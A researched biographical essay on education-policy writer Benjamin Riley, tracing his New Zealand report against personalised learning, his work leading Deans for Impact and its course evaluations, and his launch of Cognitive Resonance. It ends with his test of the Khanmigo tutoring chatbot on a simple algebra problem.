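# Benjamin Riley: from law and education policy to Deans for Impact and Cognitive Resonance

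## Law, education policy and a fellowship in New Zealand, to 2014

Benjamin Riley is an American lawyer turned education-policy specialist who writes about how people learn and how human thinking differs from AI. He founded Deans for Impact, a nonprofit that brings findings about learning into teacher training, and later Cognitive Resonance, a venture and Substack newsletter on human thought and AI. In debates about AI in schools, he is known mainly as a sceptic. His scepticism grew out of an earlier dispute over classroom technology, and he had published many of its premises by August 2014.

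Some terms recur in Riley's work. Learning science is the part of cognitive science that studies how people take in, remember and use knowledge. It distinguishes working memory, the small, short-lived store for what a person is thinking about now, from long-term memory, the large, lasting store of knowledge that thinking draws on. Personalised learning is schooling in which each student's pace or path differs, often because the student or software sets it. Teacher preparation means the university courses and other programmes that people take before they begin to teach. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next; LLMs are the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Generative AI is AI that produces text, images or other content on request. Superintelligence is a hypothetical future AI that far exceeds people at nearly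 all mental work.

### From the law to NewSchools

According to his biography at the National Education Policy Center, Riley has a bachelor's degree from the University of Washington and a law degree from Yale, and worked as a deputy attorney general of California, one of the state's staff lawyers. The biography gives no dates for that job. He then became policy director of an education nonprofit, which his author page at ASCD, an association of educators, identifies as NewSchools Venture Fund. Venture capitalists John Doerr and Brook Byers founded the fund in 1998, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups and their funders. The fund pays for new schools and new teaching tools and methods.

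In *Science, Data and Decisions in New Zealand's Education System*, Riley (2014) wrote that he had held the post for the past four years, which means he started in about 2010. The education news site The 74 gives five years, which could also be right if it counted every calendar year from 2010 to 2014. Riley's own figure is safer because he wrote it while he still held the job.

eSchool News (2013), relaying a Washington Post report, described NewSchools as intensely involved in creating and promoting the GREAT Act, a bill in the US Congress to establish new programmes for training teachers and principals. Critics objected that these programmes would escape the accountability that other state-approved programmes face, and they saw the bill as part of a movement to replace university teacher education with deregulation and competition. Riley ran the fund's policy work at the time, so he probably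 had a hand in the bill, though this is only an inference from his job title. Deans for Impact later worked with leaders of the kind of university programme that the bill's supporters wanted to compete with.

### The memo of February 2014

The New Zealand government created the Ian Axford Fellowships in 1995 to bring mid-career American professionals into its public service. According to Fulbright New Zealand's notice of Riley's closing seminar, fellows spend seven months at an agency in Wellington and write a policy report. When Riley first looked into applying, in late 2012, he wanted to study digital learning. New Zealand was paying for fast broadband in schools and had set up a body to run a network for them, and from California and Washington the country seemed far ahead. He wanted to know what should happen once the schools had broadband.

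Riley arrived at the Ministry of Education in February 2014 and found officials struggling even to frame that question. Some assumed digital learning would bring large benefits and that evidence of them would be easy to produce. Riley thought research was moving too slowly to keep up with the devices. On 28 February he sent several officials a two-page memo titled "An alternative vision for education in the digital age".

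It opens with a vision of schooling that Riley wanted to displace, saying there was very little evidence for any part of it. In this vision, children are "digital natives" who need not memorise what they can look up on Google. Schools should give up rote learning and fit lessons to each child's learning style, while teachers step back and let students direct themselves, in buildings with fewer walls and more laptops. Studies of particular technologies rarely found a measurable gain in achievement, and Riley said that at best the devices might hold students' interest.

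His explanation rests on two memory systems. Working memory is limited and, in his word, "lazy". Long-term memory holds the residue of past thought, and the more facts it holds, the better a person can use working memory to reason. A student who has not memorised the multiplication tables must use working memory for simple products, which leaves less for a harder problem. A student with a small vocabulary and little knowledge of history or geography will struggle to understand a passage about either, even with Google. People build long-term memory through practice guided by an expert, with the help of questions, examples, stories and mnemonics. Riley concluded that most classroom technology disappoints because its designers and advocates want less memorising and less guidance.

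He did not want to remove the devices from the classroom. He suggested both computer games that would assess students as they played and shared lesson plans whose effects teachers could track. He wanted technology to support what scientists know about learning, much as it had supported medicine over the previous century. From this he drew what he called a limiting principle, that schools should not pursue any use of technology that contradicts what is known about how the mind works.

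The principle is attractive because it is easy to apply, but it relies heavily on the theory behind it. Riley described no comparison between tools that fit the account of memory and tools that do not, so his explanation for the poor results remained a plausible hypothesis. In medicine, which he used as his model, doctors test even treatments that make good physiological sense, and many fail. So although the principle can screen out a bad idea, a product that satisfies it still needs a trial.

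By Riley's account, officials received the memo fairly well, but he began to think it was too narrow. He reasoned that if the purpose of school is learning, learning science should inform nearly every decision in education, whether or not a computer is involved. He had also come across the work of Sir Peter Gluckman, chief science advisor to the prime minister. Gluckman argued that scientific evidence should be a "privileged" input to policy because scientific procedures limit the influence of dogma and prior belief, though he accepted that values and public opinion must still set the goals. Riley dropped digital learning and took up the use of science and data across the whole school system, against the advice of nearly everyone he consulted.

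Gary Hawke, a historian of policy and former head of the School of Government at Victoria University of Wellington, disagreed with Gluckman. He told Riley that people who say "there is no evidence" often mean that they don't know how to relate the available evidence to the question. Riley sided with Gluckman, but Hawke's remark is a fair caution for readers of the next part of the report.

### The case against personalised learning

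Riley criticised a 2012 report by the New Zealand Council for Educational Research (NZCER), for which the education minister had written a foreword. The report set out 11 principles as "what we know about learning". Riley accepted some of them, including the claim that learners need deep knowledge in some areas to go on learning. He objected to the claims that learning has to be personalised and that learners must feel in charge of it, control its pace and rely less and less on the teacher. He thought the council had presented a view of what schools ought to value as a finding about the mind.

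Against it he set the work of Daniel Willingham, a cognitive scientist at the University of Virginia who was also his academic mentor for the fellowship. In *Why Don't Students Like School?* (2009), Willingham offers nine principles:

1. People are curious by nature but not good at thinking, and they avoid it unless conditions are right.
2. Factual knowledge has to come before skill.
3. People remember what they have thought about.
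4. They understand new things through what they already know, most of which is concrete.
5. Proficiency at a mental task takes extended practice.
6. Beginners think differently from people far along in their training.
7. Children are more alike than different in how they think and learn.
8. Intelligence varies, but sustained hard work can change it.
9. Teaching, like other complex skills, improves only with practice.

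Riley based his argument about pace on the idea that people tend to avoid thinking. If so, a child who controls the speed of the work will put off whatever is new and hard. She falls behind, finds the next topic harder still because she lacks the background for it, and eventually "switches off". Riley argued that such children need a push. His argument about path was that knowledge is cumulative, so what a child can learn next depends on what she already knows, and a beginner is badly placed to judge what that should be. He cited a 2013 paper by Paul Kirschner and Jeroen van Merriënboer, who reported that many learners neither prefer nor profit from controlling their own tasks, because they cannot assess both what a task demands and what they need. He also cited a 2006 review in which Kirschner and colleagues concluded that half a century of research had shown minimally guided teaching to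 be significantly less effective than teaching with guidance designed to support learning. He took from Willingham and David Daniel the advice that teachers should build on what students have in common.

The most striking number in Riley's case was wrong. He wrote that the education researcher John Hattie, in a 2009 synthesis, had found an effect size of 0.82 for Direct Instruction across 304 studies and 42,000 children, second only to feedback. In Direct Instruction, the teacher leads throughout, using a set curriculum, and students have little say. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread. But Hattie's *Know Thy Impact*, which reprints a chapter of the 2009 book, gives Direct Instruction 0.59, below feedback at 0.72 and reciprocal teaching (in which students take turns leading the discussion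 of a text) at 0.74. The University of Oregon's *Effect Sizes* confirms that 0.59 is the average for the same 304 studies. Riley's figure probably came from an older table of Hattie's, reproduced by The Economics Network, which lists feedback at 1.13 and direct instruction at 0.82. If scores follow a normal curve, an effect of 0.82 would lift the average student above about 79 per cent of the comparison group, and an effect of 0.59 above about 72 per cent.

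Direct instruction still does well in Hattie's 2012 ranking, reprinted in Corwin's *Appendix*, but it no longer stands out. It comes 29th of 150 influences, with "student-centered teaching" close behind at 0.54. Two other scores on the list would have served Riley better than the one he used. Student control over learning scores 0.04, close to zero, and individualised instruction scores 0.22. Both bear much more directly on the NZCER claim than the score for one teacher-led method does.

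Hattie's work only partly supports the case for direct instruction over personalised learning. He contrasts teachers who act as "activators", with an average effect of 0.60, with "facilitators", at 0.17, and he agrees that guided teaching beats unguided. Yet he also writes that no particular method or script makes the difference, and he lists "personalizing the learning", by which he means closely following each student's progress, among the things that do. Writers also use "direct instruction" to mean different things. The teacher and blogger Larry Ferlazzo (2018), in *I'm Not Sure This Big Meta-Analysis on Direct Instruction Says What Its Authors Think It Says*, remarked that Hattie's version is closer to assisted discovery than most people suppose. He added that the later meta-analysis had not compared Direct Instruction with specific alternatives. A good average effect therefore does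 not show that the method beats a well-run personalised classroom.

Riley had tried out the argument in a blog post, "Don't Personalize Learning", which started a wider debate. EdSurge's *Personalized Learning Debate Takes a Personal Turn* (2014) lists the school-funding specialist Alex Hernandez and the mathematics educator Dan Meyer among those who joined in. Feldstein (2014), in *“Personalized Learning” Is Redundant*, thought the term meant hardly anything. Paul (2016), in *Against ‘Personalized Learning’*, recalled the debate and quoted Riley's description of the term as "a head-nodder phrase". Riley returned to the subject in *Personalization vs. How People Learn*, an article for an Educational Leadership issue on getting personalisation right. He agreed to write it only if he could argue that schools should not attempt personalisation at all.

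Hernandez, then a partner at the Charter School Growth Fund, gave the fullest defence of personalization. *Should Personalization Be the Future of Learning?* reworked his and Riley's 2014 posts as a debate. Hernandez granted that students left without structure or feedback will choose badly, but replied that most schools that give students more control start by setting a minimum pace, then add coaching, goals and small-group teaching. He wanted software to cover basic skills for part of the day so that teachers could spend their time on discussion and harder problems. He also doubted that teachers choose the next step as reliably as Riley assumed. Experienced radiologists contradict themselves on a fifth of the chest X-rays they see twice, and he expected teachers' diagnoses to be no better. In his sons' kindergarten class, some children were reading chapter books while others were still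 learning the sounds of letters, and he could not see why one expectation should cover them all.

Riley replied that the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to reorganise schools, and that Hernandez himself had called the evidence "abysmal". That was a little unfair, because Hernandez had used the word while reporting what sceptics say, although he then conceded that individualised instruction had shown weak effects.

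The minimum pace is a good answer to Riley, because it removes the unlimited control that his argument depends on. But a school that imposes one concedes that children should not set the pace alone. The remaining dispute is over who should choose the next piece of work. Riley's evidence is strong against leaving that choice to the student, but much weaker against a well-designed program that chooses for her. Willingham had told him that one could imagine a path that was both cumulative and tailored to the individual. This weakness matters because Riley later brought the same arguments against AI tutors.

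The Ministry also raised the problem of definition. Its official response to a draft of the report described personalisation as teaching "optimally matched with current levels of knowledge and skill" and asked what was wrong with that in New Zealand. Riley complained that he was playing whac-a-mole. The Ministry's definition was different from the NZCER's, and a teacher who sorts a class into reading groups is matching work to ability without personalising anything. He had a point that the definition kept changing, but he didn't really disagree with the Ministry's version. In the debate with Hernandez, he called something very like it "good teaching". Riley also had support inside the Ministry from Adrienne Alton-Lee, who ran its programme for summarising education research. She warned that focusing on one-to-one exchanges between teacher and student would disadvantage the rest of the class.

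### Twenty-two schools and a problem of trust

By the time he wrote the report, Riley had visited 22 of New Zealand's roughly 2,600 public schools and, by his estimate, questioned more than 100 people there. The schools had between 18 and 1,300 students and served communities from the poorest to the richest. He did not claim that the sample was representative, and joked that he meant to reach 26 schools so that he could "misleadingly claim" to have seen one per cent of the system.

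Riley remembered one visit in particular, to a school in a poor area that was well regarded for its use of technology. He asked a girl who looked about nine, and who had spent a whole term on native trees, to tell him a fact about them without looking at a screen. "They have… leaves?" she said. He told the deputy principal that the girl would need to know facts if she hoped to go to university. The deputy principal replied that of course she would not be going. The story shows why the subject angered him, but it is weak evidence about personalised learning. One child's answer to a stranger does not show how much her difficulty was due to the method and how much to the school's low expectations of her.

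Riley had hoped to list the decisions schools face so that researchers could help with them, but he found during his fieldwork that schools seldom make decisions at identifiable moments. They try several small things at once and rarely check the results. None of the more than 50 principals and teachers he asked objected to using data in important decisions, but many distrusted what people higher up did with it. They also had some reason to question its quality. In 2012, students at the poorest schools passed 68.7 per cent of the Level 2 assessments for the national school certificate that their own teachers marked, but 51.4 per cent of those marked by outsiders. At the richest schools the figures were 86.6 and 82.2 per cent. Riley suspected generous marking or a drift towards easier credits. Michael Johnston, a former qualifications authority official, thought it more likely that students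 at richer schools had more practice at external exams.

Riley doubted that more science would be enough, drawing on the work of Dan Kahan of Yale, who studies what he calls identity-protective cognition. People depend on groups that share their values, and when a position on a factual question becomes a sign of membership, they tend to read the evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing. Those with the best grasp of science may be the most polarised, because they are better at finding fault with unwelcome findings. Riley had seen this happen in the United States with the Common Core, a set of shared school standards that about 45 states adopted with little fuss before opposition to it became a test of conservative loyalty.

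In New Zealand he thought he saw two such groups, which everyone called "the Ministry" and "the Sector". A junior policy analyst told him it would be many years before her superiors let her visit a school unsupervised. A deputy principal planned to join a cluster led by a school with strong mathematics results, to confirm her suspicion that the school was fudging them. Riley called rebuilding trust the country's highest priority in education policy. The distrust was real, and the Ministry later admitted part of it. The link to Kahan is weaker, because his studies concern disputes such as climate change, and officials and teachers can distrust each other for ordinary reasons, such as a history of poor consultation. Riley could not tell whether the distrust was ordinary or the kind Kahan studied, because he had deliberately avoided asking how it arose, for fear of seeming to take sides.

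Riley made two modest recommendations. The first, "Sector Stewardships", would send Ministry staff who volunteered to spend one to three days in schools chosen at random from those that had also volunteered. They would write no report but would bring back one problem to help the school think through. He put the cost at about $3 million a year if every school took part. The second was for the Ministry to revive Alton-Lee's research summaries. Teachers admired these summaries, which ran to 100 pages or more, but had no time to read them. Riley wanted the Ministry to hire a designer to turn the findings into interactive graphics and someone to promote them online, and then have social scientists test which ways of communicating worked. Alton-Lee, who had the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff, welcomed this second idea.

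The Ministry called Riley's concerns about assessment data very important. But it rejected his complaint that its new science advisor would report to a deputy secretary instead of the chief executive, saying the advisor would have a "direct link" to the top. Riley replied that people treat a direct link very differently from a direct line.

The sharpest exchange came after publication, when he wrote in his last blog post from New Zealand that many people who worked in or with the Ministry described the experience as "oppressive and miserable". He told the NZ Herald that an official had shown displeasure at his first post, a glowing account of a girls' school in Wellington. Katrina Casey, who led the Ministry's support for schools, replied that he had offered no evidence and that the Ministry had found no evidence of fear or mistrust among its staff, "quite the reverse in fact". But she conceded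 his main point about relations with schools, saying there had been a lack of trust because the Ministry had not listened enough to teachers and principals or involved them enough in its decisions.

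## Deans for Impact, 2015 to 2022

Riley began talking to deans of education about a year before he went to New Zealand. Sawchuk (2015), in *Ed. School Deans Join Forces to Bolster Teacher Preparation*, traced Deans for Impact to two years of informal conversations led by Riley, David Andrews, the education dean at Johns Hopkins University, and Tom Stritikus, a former dean at the University of Washington. The conversations therefore began in about early 2013, when Riley still worked for NewSchools. Sawchuk also confirmed that Riley had helped draft the GREAT Act, with its new teacher-training academies, as his job title at NewSchools had suggested. He seems to have been seeking the deans' support while promoting a rival to their programmes.

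Robert Pondiscio and Kate Stringer, in Education Next's *“Deans for Impact” Group Aims to Reform Ed Schools From Within*, cited a 2012 union survey in which fewer than half of new teachers called their training "very good" and one in three had felt unprepared on the first day. Riley complained that people could qualify as teachers without learning how memory works. He had no good measure of this in 2015. In autumn 2019, just over 1,000 trainee teachers at six colleges took a test that his organisation had written, and the results only partly supported him. According to Will (2020), in *Future Teachers Are Unfamiliar With Basic ‘Learning Science,’ Report Finds*, only 6 per cent knew that repeated exposure to information is not enough to fix it in memory, but 86 per cent understood that background knowledge helps a reader fill in what a text leaves out. The sample was not nationally representative,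 though Riley thought the colleges' scores were similar enough to justify some generalising.

### Why deans

Riley explained his strategy through the history of medical schools. In *Can Teacher-Educators Learn From Medical-School Reform?*, Riley (2015) called it a myth that Abraham Flexner's scathing 1910 report, based on visits to 155 North American medical schools, shamed the country into closing the bad ones. About 40 schools had already closed between 1906 and 1910, and the leaders of the good schools had already agreed on what a doctor's training should be, with science at its centre. Flexner later helped raise more than $500 million for schools that taught that way. Education deans had no shared view of good training, so a damning report would have given them no model to adopt. Riley wanted to build the agreement first. In *Why teacher-preparation programs must embrace a shared goal*,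 he defended academics' independence but warned that it has a substantial downside when every institution goes its own way.

The history only partly supports him. By his own account, state boards of health and others had been pressing weak medical schools to close, and the deans also sought outside pressure. On 26 January 2015, the day it launched, Deans for Impact (2015) wrote to the US education secretary, Arne Duncan, in support of proposed federal rules that would have made states rate training programmes on measures such as how many of their graduates were hired and how much those graduates' students learned. The deans promised to use "value-added" measures, which estimate a teacher's effect from students' test scores. Most of the field opposed the rules. Sawchuk counted more than 1,700 public comments, nearly all critical, and the main association of teacher colleges objected that poorly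 rated programmes would lose access to a federal grant for trainees. The deans asked for the rules to take full effect in 2018, two years sooner than the government planned.

The 18 founding members led programmes that together enrolled 15,000 future teachers a year. They included Robert Pianta of the University of Virginia, Karen Gallagher of the University of Southern California and David Steiner of Hunter College in New York, along with the heads of two newer outfits, the Relay Graduate School of Education and the Boston Teacher Residency. The Charles and Lynn Schusterman Family Foundation gave $1 million to start the group, which made its base in Austin, Texas. Members had to commit to four principles:

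- using data to improve their programmes
- measuring outcomes in common ways
- testing whether their training methods work
- being open about results and accountable for them

An earlier alliance of deans, the Holmes Group, began publishing plans for better teacher education in 1986 and petered out in the 1990s. Francesca Forzani wrote her doctoral dissertation on it and later joined the board of Deans for Impact, as she explained in the organization's *Creating lasting impact by learning from the past* (2016). Her research suggested that the Holmes Group, with more than 100 member institutions, had been too large to agree on an agenda, so Riley's members decided to keep their own group small. It had 24 members by September 2015 and 22 in 2019, according to NIU College of Education's *Laurie Elish-Piper named member dean by national Deans for Impact organization* (2019).

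Kenneth Zeichner, a professor of teacher education at the University of Washington and a critic of Riley's, told Sawchuk that reform must not depend on particular people, because "All those deans are going to be gone in a few years." A larger organisation would have the same problem. The better answer was to change the courses themselves, which Deans for Impact came to only gradually.

### *The Science of Learning*

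Its first big project was a document. Deans for Impact's *The Science of Learning* (2015) is a six-page summary of research that the deans wrote with Daniel Willingham, Riley's mentor during the New Zealand fellowship, and Paul Bruno, a former science teacher. In *Lionel Messi and The Science of Learning* (2015), the organisation called it a "program paper", meaning that it should shape training programmes as a policy paper shapes policy. It is organised around six questions that every new teacher should be able to answer:

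1. How do students understand new ideas?
2. How do they learn and retain new information?
3. How do they solve problems?
4. How does learning transfer to new situations?
5. What motivates students to learn?
6. What are the common misconceptions about how students think and learn?

Under each question, one column gives principles from cognitive science and another their implications for the classroom. The principle under the second question is that practice is essential for learning facts, but not all practice is equal. Reviews of memory experiments had found that people retain material longer when they space out their practice, and that trying to recall material preserves it better than other kinds of study. The deans therefore advised teachers to return to content over weeks or months and to give quizzes that count for little or nothing.

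A question on the 2019 test applied that advice to a teacher's decision. A class needs to remember some facts about the branches of US government. The teacher can run a review game in which students recall the facts several times in one lesson, or give a short quiz once a week for ten weeks. Both make students recall the facts, but the quiz spreads the practice out, so it should work better. Will reported that 13 per cent of the trainees chose the quiz and 60 per cent the game. The quiz probably also involves more practice in total, so the question does not isolate the effect of spacing, but the quiz is the right choice either way. Riley thought trainees were confusing engagement with learning.

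Much of the paper restates ideas Riley had taken from Willingham in 2014, such as the value of memorised facts and the difference between beginners and experts. Its material on motivation is less familiar from his earlier work. The deans wrote that students do better when their motivation comes from their own values or interest, and that teachers can help them feel more in control by having them set goals for improvement. Riley had objected when the New Zealand council claimed that learners must feel in charge. His objection is compatible with the paper, since setting a goal is not the same as choosing the pace or the next topic, but the paper is closer to the council's view than his polemics suggested.

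Riley set out his own programme in a 2016 essay for EdSurge, *Bursting the Personalization Bubble*. He argued that teachers, informed by learning science, should design what students do, that students should do much of it together, and that technology should mainly find opportunities for them to learn from one another. Dan Meyer, who had joined the 2014 debate, gave him an example from the maths software company Desmos, in which a program could identify two students with different answers to the same problem and have them argue about it.

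The essay also addressed the weak point in his case against personalised learning, in which software chooses the student's work. Riley now wrote that no algorithm was close to being able to judge what a student had learned. Better software than existed in 2016 could overturn that claim, but not his argument based on how memory works. The emphasis on social learning was also mostly new. He cited no experiments for it, only classrooms he had admired and conversations with teachers and people in education technology, so some of his criticism of the New Zealand council could also be made of him. He ended with a civic reason, that public schools should bring a divided country together.

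### Changing the courses

By March 2016 people had opened the paper more than 15,000 times, according to Deans for Impact's *Translating The Science of Learning* (2016), and four member deans had volunteered to try ways of building it into their programmes. Staff and deans also visited one another's campuses for several days at a time to discuss what was going wrong. The organisation later added Impact Academy, a year-long fellowship with coaching for people who run training programmes.

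Deans for Impact began its policy work with the problem that most deans could not find out how their graduates fared. In *From Chaos to Coherence*, it asked states to give programmes data on their graduates' performance and proposed a new certification for programmes organised around such outcomes. The organisation's *2025 in Review* dates this report to 2017, but ASU Now's *ASU education dean joins call for more transparency* (2016) covered its release in the week of 1 March 2016. In *Phi Delta Kappan*, Gallagher and two colleagues gave an example of how such data could be used. A school district in Oregon shared its classroom observations with Western Oregon University, whose staff found that their graduates were weaker than others at managing a class and set about correcting this.

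The most ambitious effort was Learning by Scientific Design, a network of colleges that would rebuild their courses around learning science. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (2019), the philanthropy of Priscilla Chan and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, funded it with a $1.5 million grant. Six programmes took part in the first two years. Trainees first studied a principle and the teaching it calls for. They then analysed written or filmed lessons, revised lesson plans to apply the principle, and rehearsed parts of a lesson. All six programmes covered the principle that students should think about the meaning of what they are supposed to remember.

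On a test at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, trainee teachers chose between two multiplication lessons. In one, students glue Cheerios to paper in four rows of five. In the other, they produce diagrams and story problems to match multiplication expressions. Students in the first lesson may spend it thinking about glue rather than multiplication. Every trainee who had taken two semesters of the new courses picked the second lesson, as did 42 per cent of a comparison group.

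### What the evaluation measured

Deans for Impact's *Deepening Meaning and Learning* contains the fullest evaluation from Riley's time there. It opens with a journalist's question about whether the organisation was changing how teachers would teach, and answers with an unqualified yes.

The study was cross-sectional, with different people tested in each of the two rounds. In spring 2020, before the new courses, 750 trainees at the six programmes took the test. A year later, 785 took it. The pandemic had disrupted the changes, so some of this second group had received far more of the new teaching than others. The researchers sorted nearly all of the second group by how much they had received and adjusted the results for characteristics such as race, sex and type of programme. The scores below are for the principle that all six programmes taught.

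| Group | Trainees | Average score (% correct) | Adjusted difference from 2020 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, before the new courses | 750 | 58 | – |
| 2021, no new teaching | 300 | 58 | −0.9 (not significant) |
| 2021, low amount | 249 | 66 | +6.0 |
| 2021, medium amount | 131 | 69 | +8.9 |
| 2021, high amount | 101 | 76 | +16.2 |

This is decent evidence that the courses taught trainees something. Scores rose with the amount of teaching, and trainees who had none did no better than the year before. Scores barely changed on feedback, a principle that no programme had built into its new courses.

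However, the researchers did not assign trainees to groups at random, and everyone in the high group came from two institutions, although the researchers reported that allowing for differences between programmes left the estimates unchanged. Scores on motivation, which no programme had targeted either, were four to six points higher in all the groups that took new courses. The lessons may have helped with those questions too, or those trainees may have differed in some other way. On one question, trainees in 2021 who had received no new teaching had about three times the odds of choosing one of the correct answers that trainees had in 2020, so much of the improvement on that answer did not come from the courses. The organisation also wrote the test and helped design the courses, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with its vocabulary.

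There was less evidence about actual teaching. Observers watched between three and seven trainees at each institution in each round, except at Temple University in 2020, where they watched none. The share of trainees who made at least moderate use of examples and contrasting non-examples rose from 4 of 29 to 15 of 23. The observers were the programmes' own staff and someone from Deans for Impact, who would have known whether the courses had changed. Nobody measured what school students learned. One Louisiana teacher said her students' pass rates had gone "way up", but hers is a single case with no comparison.

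Deans for Impact (2022) reported that trainees in a later Tennessee project, on teaching with good curriculum materials, scored an average of 25 percentage points higher on their last test than on their first. This comparison alone does not show how much they would have learned without the project.

The organisation's larger numbers measure reach. By summer 2022, it said it had served leaders from more than 150 programmes and that its work supported programmes preparing 34,000 teachers a year. Its page for the *Learning by Scientific Design Network* lists 16,000 school students "impacted", a figure that doesn't measure how those students did. After seven years, Deans for Impact could show that trainees in redesigned courses knew more learning science. It had early signs that they taught differently, but no good evidence that children learned more.

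### The critics

The first attacks were about accountability. In the National Education Policy Center's *Teacher Education to USDOE*, P. L. Thomas, an education professor at Furman University, accused the deans of helping the government ruin their own discipline. He argued that three decades of standards and tests had failed in schools, and that better teachers cannot achieve much where poor conditions prevent children from learning. In a review for the same center, Marilyn Cochran-Smith and colleagues added that policies requiring teacher educators to act on evidence were not themselves based on evidence.

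The deans replied that they wanted the data in order to improve. Jack Gillette, then a dean at Lesley University, called such information "necessary but not sufficient", since someone still has to make sense of it. The Oregon case supports that use of data, but it does not justify ratings with penalties attached, which the deans had also endorsed. By April 2022, the emphasis had shifted. The organisation's list of core activities that month included the fellowship, the learning-science network and advocacy for better-prepared teachers, but not value-added scores.

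Other critics examined the group's funding and personnel ties. Ravitch (2015), in *New Reformer Group Created for Ed School Deans*, passed on an analysis by Mercedes Schneider, a teacher and blogger. Schneider noted that in 2013 the Schusterman foundation had given more than $1 million to Teach for America, which sends graduates into schools after five weeks' training, and $500,000 to NewSchools. She warned the deans that Riley might use them as a testing ground for his academies, but acknowledged that she might be wrong. Sawchuk had also found that a former NewSchools colleague of Riley's ran education grants at the foundation, and that his former boss at NewSchools was overseeing the federal rules.

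The connections were real, and they make the group's early enthusiasm for test-based accountability less surprising. But Riley did not act as Schneider feared. In his 2016 essay he cited his former employer as an example of thinking he opposed, because it wanted students to choose the pace and type of their own learning. A year later, in Deans for Impact's *The roots of change in teacher preparation*, he attacked programmes that make training "fast, cheap, and easy" and states that were dropping the training requirement altogether. His model was now the American business school, which deans, professors and foundations had transformed between 1945 and 1970. He expected the same change in education to take decades.

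Criticism of market-based reform returned in 2019, when more than 350 deans and other leaders signed a statement against it in teacher education, Language Magazine reported. They agreed that their programmes needed to change. In the extract published in Ravitch (2019), *Education Deans for Justice and Equity Speak Out Against Market-Based Disruption*, they objected to "thin" equity, which treats injustice as a limit on individual freedom and tries to cure it with incentives. Ravitch contrasted the signatories with Deans for Impact. Riley's organisation had a partial answer in its network, where trainees learned to notice when a teacher gives struggling students easier and emptier work. On a question about this, 63 per cent of trainees who had received the most new teaching answered correctly, against 31 per cent of those who had received none. That is a worthwhile kind of fairness, but it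 is limited to the classroom, and the signatories were talking about injustice in institutions.

Some thought the project told teacher educators nothing new. Jerry R. Thomas, dean of education at the University of North Texas, wrote in *Learning-Science Agenda of Deans’ Group Is Questioned* (2015) that deans and their staff already asked all six questions regularly. The 2019 test fairly answers this criticism, at least for the six colleges that took it, because asking a question in class does not ensure that trainees can answer it.

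A related worry is that cognitive science is too narrow a basis for training teachers. The deans had conceded in 2015 that their paper did not cover everything a new teacher should know. Willingham went further in an article for a teachers' union magazine, which Will quoted. He thought that practices consistent with the science were more likely to succeed, but that inconsistency was "not a deal breaker", and that teachers should draw their confidence from seeing lessons work. His rule is gentler and sounder than Riley's limiting principle of 2014.

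### The handover

On 8 April 2022, Deans for Impact announced in *DFI announces search for next executive director* (2022) that Riley would step down that year. After a five-month search, the board chose Valerie Sakimura, a founding team member who had run the organisation's programmes for seven years and, like Riley, had once worked at NewSchools. She was to take over in October 2022, according to Deans for Impact (2022). Riley had already left that summer, according to Deans for Impact's *A generational mission*, which gives his tenure as eight years. That figure must include the months of planning before the launch.

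His public explanation for leaving was brief and gave no hint of a quarrel. He compared himself to a parent who hopes the child "eventually no longer needs you". He said he was proud that the organisation had become a store of knowledge about how students learn and how to put that into practice. His next venture, Cognitive Resonance, would apply the same science to AI.

Under Sakimura, Deans for Impact (2026) published a second edition of *The Science of Learning* in May 2026 and said it had supported nearly 300 programmes. The same week, the journalist Holly Korbey, who had endorsed the new edition, wrote in *What will it take to change teacher prep in the U.S.?* (2026) that American teachers' knowledge of cognitive science and evidence-based teaching was still "all over the place".

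## Founding Cognitive Resonance, 2023 to 2024

Riley's successor took over Deans for Impact in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Until then, Riley had followed AI only loosely, partly through Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the methods behind LLMs. In a My EdTech Life podcast interview, *Navigating AI and Human Cognition with Benjamin Riley*, he recalled that his first conversation with ChatGPT stunned and slightly scared him. He texted his father, a neuroscientist, to ask, "Dad, have we done it?"

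AI was at first a side interest. On the podcast, Riley mentioned no other job between Deans for Impact and Cognitive Resonance, which he said he launched in April 2024. In its launch post, *Building Human Knowledge to Halt AI Hype*, he wrote that he had spent a year talking to leading researchers to work out a basic "mental model" of how generative AI operates. He came to think that cognitive science could make the technology understandable to almost any reasonably educated adult. The Substack newsletter also began in 2024. The launch post is the earliest entry in Cognitive Resonance's *Sitemap* (2024), and Riley published 39 more posts by the end of the year.

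Riley described Cognitive Resonance as a "think and do" tank and consultancy, meant to change both how people think about generative AI and what they do with it. He placed himself between those who expect AI to improve every part of life and those who expect it to wipe out humanity, and called it simply a tool with predictable strengths and limits. But he was more critical of the optimists from the start. The launch post promised occasional "snarky" pieces about overhyped claims for AI, but nothing similar about overblown fears.

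Cognitive Resonance is a small business that operates from Austin and sells workshops, consulting and talks. It produces papers only "on a limited basis", according to its *Resources*. Riley is its founder and chief executive, and perhaps its only permanent member. In the August 2025 *Reader mailbag*, he reported 2,500 active subscribers. The business's income is not public, but it presumably comes from the workshops, consulting and talks, since the newsletter and the main publication are free.

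Riley therefore earns at least part of his living by explaining what AI cannot do, which gives him a commercial reason to stress its limits. Others face commercial pressure not to voice doubts. One education consultant who sent a question for the mailbag asked him to use a false name, for fear of losing work by seeming doubtful about AI. Riley also said that feedback from his workshops suggests people become more cautious about AI once they learn how it works. That may be true, but he gave no figures, and people can become more cautious without understanding the technology any better.

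### The pen and the crayon

Riley set out his case against AI tutors in spring 2024 in Education Next's *Generative AI in Education*. He began with Thomas Edison's 1913 prediction that films would make school books obsolete within a decade. He then turned to Bill Gates, who had said in April 2023 that AI would be as good a tutor as any human within 18 months, and to Sal Khan, who thought AI would probably bring the biggest transformation in the history of education. Khan's nonprofit, Khan Academy, was marketing a tutoring chatbot called Khanmigo to schools.

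Riley tried Khanmigo on a short algebra problem. A pen and a crayon cost $2.50 together, and the crayon costs $2 less than the pen. If the pen costs P, the crayon costs P − 2, so:

P + (P − 2) = 2.50

Collecting the two Ps gives 2P − 2 = 2.50. Adding 2 to both sides gives 2P = 4.50, so the pen costs $2.25 and the crayon 25 cents. Riley played the student and asked for help simplifying the equation. He worked correctly and explained his steps, but Khanmigo kept hinting that he had made a mistake, without saying where. In an interview with Riley, The 74 added that the chatbot eventually asked him to rethink whether 2 + 2.5 = 4.5, the sum needed to get to 2P = 4.50.

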